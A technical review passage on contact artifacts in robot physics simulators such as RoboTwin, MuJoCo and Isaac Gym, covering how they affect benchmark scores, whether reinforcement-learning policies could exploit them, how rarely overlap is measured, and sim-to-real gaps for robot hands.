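LingBot-VA's improvement from 89 to 98 could be due to chance. The two sets of attempts shared 83 starting scenes. LingBot-VA succeeded on 8 of these only in the repaired engine and on 2 only in the released one. If the repair made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in nine. The disappearance of the artifacts and HyVLA's larger test are much stronger evidence than this improvement.

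The repair also made the simulator's ranking of five models agree better with their ranking on a real robot, raising the correlation from 0.40 to 0.97. But the best four models were within four successes of one another in 30 real trials, so different outcomes in a few trials could have changed their order.

### Successes that depended on a throw

Neither model had received a reward for using the artifact. According to *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* (2026), LingBot-VA learned RoboTwin's tasks from 27,500 demonstrations. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) describes similar training for HyVLA, with reinforcement learning only on real robots.

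The artifacts hurt both models more often than they helped. On the container tasks, an artifact occurred in 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures and in 19 of its successes. Of those successes, 16 were on the can task, where a thrown can may land back in the basket. Zhou and colleagues replayed all 19 with a push-out limit on the thrown object for 0.3 seconds around the artifact, and 10 became failures. So did 3 of HyVLA's 4 successes with an artifact. With the same limit, 21 of LingBot-VA's 40 failures became successes, so the artifacts caused about twice as many failures as successes for that model.

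The 10 lost successes are the closest thing in this literature to a measurement of what happens when an artifact is removed, but they don't show that the model would have failed without it. A replay sends the recorded commands even if the model chose some of them in response to the throw. With the can in a different place, those commands might knock it over, while the model might have adapted.

As a control, the researchers applied the same limit to 133 episodes without an artifact, and no outcome changed, so the limit itself is unlikely to make successful attempts fail. However, they applied it when the gripper first touched an object, and the artifacts usually came after the gripper released the object.

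Replays in the repaired engine give weaker support. On replay, 9 of the 19 successes with an artifact failed (47%), compared with 27 of the 197 without one (14%). But 20 of those 27 failures were on the can task, where LingBot-VA had 51 successes without an artifact. Their failure rate was therefore about 39%, not far below the 47% for successes with an artifact.

#### What a reward would do with them

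Researchers train policies by reinforcement learning in the same benchmark, RoboTwin. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised a policy's success on ten RoboTwin tasks from 45.9% to 61.3%. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026) describes training on seven RoboTwin tasks, including placement and stacking, with a reward of 1 if the success check passes and 0 otherwise. Under such a reward, a policy gets the same reward for a can that bounces back into the basket as for one that stays there.

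A good policy would probably still learn to avoid the artifact. On the can task, LingBot-VA succeeded in 43% of attempts with an artifact and 96% of attempts without one, so artifacts lower its average reward.

A lucky throw could be an improvement for a policy that usually fails. GRPO, a common training method, compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that beat the group's average. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, that success is 0.875 above the average. If seven succeed, each success is only 0.125 above it. An undeserved success therefore counts seven times as much early in training, when the policy has few good attempts to learn from.

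*RLinf-VLA* (2025) used GRPO on RoboTwin and raised the success rate on one task from about 10% to 96%. In a preliminary test on physical robots, reinforcement learning in simulation also improved performance over imitation alone, so at least part of what the policy learns works outside the simulator.

Demonstrations can pass on artifacts too. When Zhou and colleagues ran RoboTwin's scripted demonstration of the can task from 60 starting scenes, 18 runs contained an artifact, and at least 9 of those passed the success check. A model that copies such a run learns to put the can where the script did, even if the engine throws it from that spot.

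### Objects that stick to an open gripper

In RoboLab, a benchmark of 120 tasks on NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, some objects stayed attached to the gripper after it opened. In one episode a plate rose 10 cm while touching only one finger, and in another a drill hung from a finger past the edge of the table.

The detector detects sudden motion, so it missed this error, which a person noticed while reviewing the videos. Zhou and colleagues then wrote a separate rule. It flags an episode if, half a second after the gripper opens, the object touches only the fingers and then moves at least 10 cm with them within two seconds. The rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes. The researchers checked 20 of these by eye and found that in 10 the object stuck to the gripper or passed through it. They have not traced the cause.

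Only 5 of the 179 flagged episodes (about 3%) succeeded, compared with 18% of all episodes. RoboLab's tasks often require the robot to let go of an object, so sticking hurts performance there. Sticking could help a policy rewarded only for lifting, as with the cup that stuck to the gripper in the Midas tests.

### Limits of the detector and the push-out limit

On RoboTwin's can task, five robotics engineers judged 37 of 40 flagged events physically implausible. But only 26% of flagged episodes on RoboLab and 30% on RoboDojo, another Isaac Sim benchmark, contained real artifacts. The false alarms on RoboLab included a shelf rack that slid on the table. Across these two benchmarks, the reviewers found one missed artifact in 200 unflagged episodes. The detector is therefore useful for choosing which episodes a person should watch, but its raw counts on these benchmarks greatly overstate the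 number of artifacts.

It also detects only objects that start moving too fast. It would miss a peg sinking slowly into a wall, a tool creeping through a grip, or a foot that gains a little extra traction at every step.

The diagnosis does not necessarily apply to other cases either. On RoboDojo, PhysX's GPU code also reported deep contacts at thin walls between objects that weren't touching, but that code doesn't depend on the faulty threshold. In one LIBERO episode, MuJoCo reported a contact 242.8 mm deep between a mug and part of a microwave, while its distance calculation gave 1.4 mm.

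LIBERO also contains real overlaps caused by its stored starting positions. In 650 of 2,000 scenes, objects begin up to 37.7 mm inside the floor or a table, and MuJoCo pushes them out at up to 1.83 m/s. The objects settle before the policy acts, and the tested policy scored about the same in those scenes as in the others.

Keeping a push-out limit on for the whole episode would be simpler than repairing the engine, but it changes the task. With a limit of 1 m/s throughout, LingBot-VA's success at placing various objects in a basket fell from 18 to 10 out of 20, although it improved on the can and bowl tasks. The limit may have let the fingers sink further into objects during the grasp, but Zhou and colleagues do not identify the reason.

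### Testing whether a trained policy relies on an artifact

The same tools could test a policy that learned by reinforcement inside the engine, which Zhou and colleagues did not do. Four results together would make a strong case:

1. The artifact becomes more common as training proceeds, and episodes that contain it earn more reward than comparable ones that don't. An artifact that stays equally common is more likely to be an accident.
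2. When the researcher replays successful episodes with the artifact suppressed, many more of them fail than in a control group. The control should receive the same change at the same stage of the task, such as just after the release.
3. The policy also earns less when it acts freely in the repaired engine. This deals with the weakness of replays, because the policy can respond to what happens.
4. A second policy, trained in the repaired engine, does well there. Otherwise the first policy's loss might only mean that the repaired engine makes the task harder.

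The can task would be a good place to start, because the repair changes a single number and the false contact depends partly on where the policy puts the can. Recording with SimuGuard adds 7.5 to 11.6 ms to each step in SAPIEN, or three to five minutes for an episode of about 25,000 steps, the average length of the failed episodes that the researchers replayed. Recording all 5,120 training episodes per task in *FluxVLA Engine* could therefore add 11 to 17 days of computing time. Recording a few hundred episodes at several points during training would be enough to see whether the artifact was becoming more common.

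## Why approximate contact is kept, and how rarely its effects are measured

Recording every contact slows training, and computing every contact more accurately can slow it too. Designers keep approximate contact models partly for speed, but also because they want a model that gives a single answer and responds smoothly to small changes.

### Speed, a single answer and smooth responses

*Convex and analytically-invertible dynamics with contacts and constraints* (2014), by Emanuel Todorov, one of MuJoCo's developers, describes the engine's soft contact model. Todorov reports that MuJoCo takes 0.1 ms to compute each step of a simulated humanoid with 27 degrees of freedom and 10 contacts. The simulation is stable with steps of 10 ms, so it can run 100 times faster than real time on one core of a desktop computer.

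Soft contact helps make such long steps possible. MuJoCo's default time constant of 20 ms is the shortest its safeguard now allows with a 10 ms step. A designer who reduces overlap by shortening the time constant to 4 ms must also shorten the step to 2 ms. If each step takes as long to compute as before, the humanoid simulation runs at only 20 times real time.

Parallel training makes speed even more valuable. Abuelsamen reports that OpenAI used 6,144 processor cores and eight graphics processors for 30 hours to train a simulated hand to turn a cube. Isaac Gym reproduced the result in under an hour on one graphics processor. The speedup probably comes more from keeping the physics, observations and rewards on that processor than from Isaac Gym's approximate contact.

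Physics can also take up only a small part of training time. In MuJoCo Playground, a collection of training tasks, updating the policy takes most of the time and physics only a few percent. If physics takes 5%, a contact method that makes it take five times as long adds just 20% to the training time. The slowdown could be larger for hands, which have many contacts at once.

A single answer matters most to people who want to work backwards from motion to force. For a frictionless contact in MuJoCo, the force is

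f = max(0, (a_ref − a₁) / R)

where a₁ is the acceleration with which the surfaces actually separate, a_ref the acceleration that the contact's spring and damper aim for, and R the softness. The formula needs a positive R, because with hard contact the motion alone may not determine the forces, as with the four-legged table. Todorov reports that this backward calculation is about ten times faster than the forward one, and MuJoCo's documentation recommends it for analysing recorded data. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* also lists it as a convenience: *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes the soft, unique response as useful for repeated simulation and optimisation. Reinforcement learning benefits less, since it never needs the backward calculation.

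Smoothness was a design goal too. MuJoCo's documentation says a contact model should suit numerical optimisation, and the University of Washington's *Modeling and Simulation of Multi-Joint Dynamics with Contact* page describes "contact smoothing" as a way to make optimal control easier. Suppose an optimiser is used to plan how a finger pushes a box, but its current plan stops the finger 1 mm short. With hard contact, moving the finger 0.1 mm further has no effect on the box, so the optimiser gets no information about which direction is better. If the model lets the finger push slightly before it touches, the box moves a little, and the optimiser can use that movement to improve the plan.

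Reinforcement learning gets a similar effect from random exploration. If the finger's stopping point varies with a standard deviation of 1 mm, about 16% of attempts reach the box, and their rewards show that moving further is better. Abuelsamen cites a proof by Pang and colleagues that this random smoothing and one form of mathematical smoothing give the same local model of contact. A policy can therefore get much of the benefit of soft contact without using it, as long as some of its random attempts succeed.

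### Obstacles that a robot may pass through

A small four-legged robot rarely learns to climb a block taller than itself through random attempts, because it runs into the block and almost no variation of its steps carries it over the top. In *Robot Parkour Learning*, Zhuang, Fu and colleagues (2023) solved this by letting the robot pass through obstacles early in training. They borrowed the idea from direct collocation, a planning method that can let a trajectory break the laws of physics with a penalty and then reduces the violations.

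They trained separate policies in Isaac Gym for climbing, leaping over gaps, crawling under barriers and tilting to squeeze through slits. The basic reward encouraged forward motion at a target speed and discouraged wasted energy. While the obstacles were penetrable, the robot also received

r = −Σ (α·1[p] + β·d(p)) · vₓ

at each step. The sum covers points p sampled inside the robot's body. The term 1[p] is 1 if a point is inside an obstacle and 0 otherwise, d(p) is its depth, and vₓ is the robot's forward speed. For climbing, α and β were both 0.01. The researchers placed extra points around the hips and shoulders, which contain the motors, so that overlap there cost more.

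Multiplying the penalty by the robot's forward speed, vₓ, makes the total penalty for passing through an obstacle about the same at any speed. At 50 control steps a second, a robot crossing a 0.8 m block at 1 m/s spends 40 steps inside it, while one sprinting at 4 m/s spends 10. With a fixed penalty per step, sprinting would therefore cut the total by three quarters. *Humanoid Parkour Learning* later used the speed of each body point instead of the robot's forward speed, so the penalty also applies when a foot swings sideways into an obstacle.

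An automatic curriculum made the obstacles more difficult if a robot's overlap penalty had been small in the previous episode, and easier otherwise. Climbing blocks ranged from 20 to 45 cm. After 12 hours of this training, the researchers made the obstacles solid, removed the penalty and trained for another 6 hours. For comparison, they trained other policies with solid obstacles from the start. The table gives success rates in simulation, on obstacles more difficult than those in training.

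| Skill | Solid obstacles throughout | Penetrable obstacles, then solid |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0% | 95% |
| Leap | 0% | 82% |
| Crawl | 93% | 100% |
| Tilt | 86% | 100% |

The method made little difference to crawling, which the robot could learn anyway, but without it the robot never learned to climb or leap. A bonus for exploring unfamiliar situations did not help with those two skills. The comparison doesn't show that overlap alone was responsible, because the policies trained without overlap probably also lost the adaptive curriculum. The curriculum used the overlap penalty to measure progress, which can't work with solid obstacles.

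A policy that walks through a block benefits from a contact artifact that its designers allowed. The last 6 hours work like the removal test for a contact exploit, because any behaviour that depends on deep overlap stops earning reward and training has to replace it. IndustReal's overlap penalty was meant instead to discourage overlap that the engine had failed to prevent.

Zhuang and colleagues then trained one policy to imitate all the specialised ones, with only the robot's own sensors and a depth camera as input. On a real robot, it climbed 40 cm blocks in eight of ten trials and crossed 60 cm gaps at the same rate.

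Relaxing the physics doesn't always help. ManipTrans, a method for teaching robot hands to copy human movements, starts training with no gravity and high friction and gradually returns both to normal. Abuelsamen reports that DexMachina, which presents a similar method, rebuilt this curriculum, tested it on its own tasks and found it no better than having no curriculum. The two papers used different simulators and tasks, which may explain the disagreement.

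### A nut without a thread

Designers can also leave out a difficult contact. In *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Skills from Imperfect Simulations*, Hsieh, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) trained a five-fingered hand to fasten nuts and turn screwdrivers. They simulated the nut as a thick triangular block with no thread, which turns on a hinge attached to a fixed cylinder. The policy therefore can't exploit threads slipping through each other, which Factory's success check would have allowed. The contact between fingers and nut is still approximate.

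The researchers made the nut thick because the policy might otherwise have learned to push hard from below. They don't report how much reward that strategy earned or whether it would have worked with real fingers, so the design choice is not evidence of a contact exploit.

The policy trained for 1.5 billion steps and learned a useful finger movement, but it could not complete either task on the real robot. Hsieh and colleagues instead used it to collect training data. A person steered the real arm and switched the learned finger movement on and off while the robot recorded its joint positions and fingertip forces. With touch and a short history of observations as inputs, a new policy trained on these recordings completed on average 95 to 98.75% of the fastening, depending on the shape of the nut, in ten trials per shape.

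Simple physics was therefore enough to teach the finger movement, but fastening a nut also required information about threads and touch, which came from real contacts.

Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of a Good Thing*, argue more generally that a realistic simulation can get in the way of learning. In their example, the stiffness a robot's position controllers need rises with the fourth power of its size, but the torque available from its motors rises only with the third. A robot twice as large needs 16 times the stiffness but has only 8 times the torque, so random exploratory commands reach the motors' limits sooner.

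A position paper describes one case study, in which researchers first trained a policy for the Apollo humanoid in a simplified simulator without joint friction, delays or torque limits. They then trained a second policy to reproduce the first one's movements in a MuJoCo model that they had checked against the real robot, and ran this second policy on Apollo without further training. The paper gives no success rates. It also leaves contact almost untouched, so it supports learning in stages more than it supports approximate contact.

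### How overlap goes unmeasured

Zhuang and colleagues measured overlap at every step and then removed it. Researchers who train robot hands seldom do either. Of the 113 methods in Abuelsamen's October 2026 survey, 85 don't address how far the hand sinks into the object, and Abuelsamen could not determine whether another 16 do. The remaining 12 deal with overlap in some form.

Any depths they report come from reference poses or movements prepared before the policy runs. DexTrack, a method for following recorded human movements, calculates the maximum depth only for its input movements. TopoRetarget limits overlap when it converts human movements for a robot hand, but doesn't measure it again once the policy moves the hand in simulation. No paper in the survey gives the depth at a fingertip pressing on an object to hold it.

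D-Grasp comes closest to measuring the effects of approximate contact. It reports an overlap volume for a pose that its own policy reached, but the researchers calculated it afterwards, from a single frame, using detailed shapes that the simulator never used. They report no overlap for the simplified shapes inside the simulator.

Missing measurements make success rates harder to interpret. D-Grasp warns in its appendix that a deeply overlapping reference grasp can score well because the object gets caught inside the hand's mesh and can't fall. Frau-Alfaro and colleagues studied handovers in which a robot hand takes an object from another hand. The success rate often quoted for their study is 94%, but according to Abuelsamen's survey, this figure includes episodes in which the simulator failed to resolve the collisions and the object passed through the giver's hand. The survey doesn't report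 how many. In both cases an artifact can raise the score, although neither shows that a policy learned to cause it.

Overlap isn't difficult to measure, and NVIDIA's public training code for Isaac Gym already calculates it for its assembly tasks. Abuelsamen suggests reporting the maximum and average depth over 100 simulated episodes, along with the share of frames in which the overlap is deeper than 2 mm. These measurements should not be part of the reward, because a policy trained to reduce them may learn to lower the measured overlap without improving the contact.

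Nobody has tried this protocol yet, and the 2 mm limit is only a convention. Recordings of human grasps in the GRAB dataset overlap by 3.25 mm on average. Rigid models don't capture how real fingertips flatten, so an overlap of a few millimetres may be normal for a good grasp. The depth of the overlap alone also wouldn't show that a policy depended on it.

The survey has weaknesses. Abuelsamen worked alone and used a language model to help take notes, and the original search missed D-Grasp. A recheck of 25 of the 85 papers found no overlooked measurements, but up to 8 of the 85 could still contain one. The survey also covers only robot hands with several fingers, so it leaves out work such as that of Tang and colleagues, who measured overlap during training for assembly with a simpler gripper, and Zhou and colleagues, who recorded it in their container tasks.

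### The overlaps in DeXtreme's replays

In *DeXtreme*, Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) trained a four-fingered Allegro hand in Isaac Gym to turn a cube to one target orientation after another. When they took states recorded on the real robot and replayed them in the simulator with physics switched on, the hand and cube sometimes overlapped. Abuelsamen reports that people commonly cite this as a failure of the contact model.

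Handa and colleagues give a different explanation, which is that the real robot located the cube with cameras and its estimates were slightly wrong. On simulated test images, where the true position was known, the average error was 1.9 to 6.9 mm, depending on the axis, and 5.3° in rotation. An error of several millimetres can easily place the cube inside a finger before the engine computes any contact force.

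This doesn't rule out errors in the contact model. Because the replayed positions were unreliable, the researchers couldn't use them to adjust the cube's simulated physics, and any contact errors went undetected. The physics step was 1/60 of a second. Unless the engine divided it further, a fingertip moving at 0.3 m/s would travel 5 mm in each step. Nobody reported how deeply the fingers and cube overlapped during training.

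### Contact errors, cameras and motors

Policies for robot hands often do worse on real hardware than in simulation. One policy in *DeXtreme*, trained with manually chosen random variations in the physics, averaged about 35 successes in a row in simulation and between 10 and 15 on the real hand, depending on the day. Handa and colleagues name several possible causes, including the position estimates, too little variety in training and a faulty thumb, but they ran no experiment to separate them.

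Some researchers suspect that policies fail because they learned to exploit the simulated physics. The suspicion is reasonable, and the evolved soft robots that drew energy from the floor are a convincing example of such exploitation. Narang and colleagues say from experience that it is common, but no study in Abuelsamen's survey shows that an exploit caused a particular failure on a real hand. The survey also notes that the PenSpin team, who developed a pen-spinning method, blamed a gap between simulated and real physics without running an experiment to isolate it.

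Handa and colleagues observed that policies trained with identical settings but different random seeds performed similarly in simulation but quite differently on the real hand, which fits this suspicion. Some policies may have relied on errors in the simulator, but they may also have differed in how well they coped with poor position estimates or in how hard they drove the motors.

For hands, the evidence that perception and actuation matter more than contact is somewhat better, since they account for most of the identified causes in Abuelsamen's survey. In one study, a team trained a policy with each of several simulated models of its robot. The policy from the most accurate model succeeded in 8 of 10 real grasps, and the one from the least accurate succeeded in none. However, the error covered the dynamics model as a whole, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the motors from that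 of contact.

OpenAI's earlier experiments with a cube test perception more directly. *DeXtreme* reports that a hand averaged 15.2 successes in a row when it located the cube with cameras, and 18.8 with a much more accurate motion-capture system. Locking the wrist raised the average to 26.4. Each average is uncertain by 5 to 8 successes, so better perception may have helped only slightly or not at all. Perception errors evidently weren't the only thing limiting that hand.

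The list of known causes is also biased towards things that are easy to measure. Engineers can compare a motor's position with its command, or a camera's estimate with motion capture. They are unlikely to identify simulated overlap or contact forces as the cause of a failure if they rarely measure them. The survey's finding that perception and actuation usually explain the gap is therefore better evidence about the cases researchers have investigated than about the rest.

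The answer must also depend on the task. Le Lidec and colleagues found that the choice of contact model hardly affected a quadruped on flat ground, but that result does little to predict what happens to a peg with 0.5 mm of clearance. A contact error can also cause problems for a real robot even if the agent never exploited it in simulation, as probably happened to the humanoid that trained with simplified body shapes.

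A fair test would train policies for the same hand with two contact models, one soft and one more accurate, and track the real object by motion capture so that camera errors had little effect on the results. Both policies would need the same motor model and enough real trials. With ten trials each, the most common number in Abuelsamen's survey, even a difference of ten successes to six could be due to chance. By the survey's calculation, detecting a difference of 20 percentage points requires 57 matched pairs of trials.
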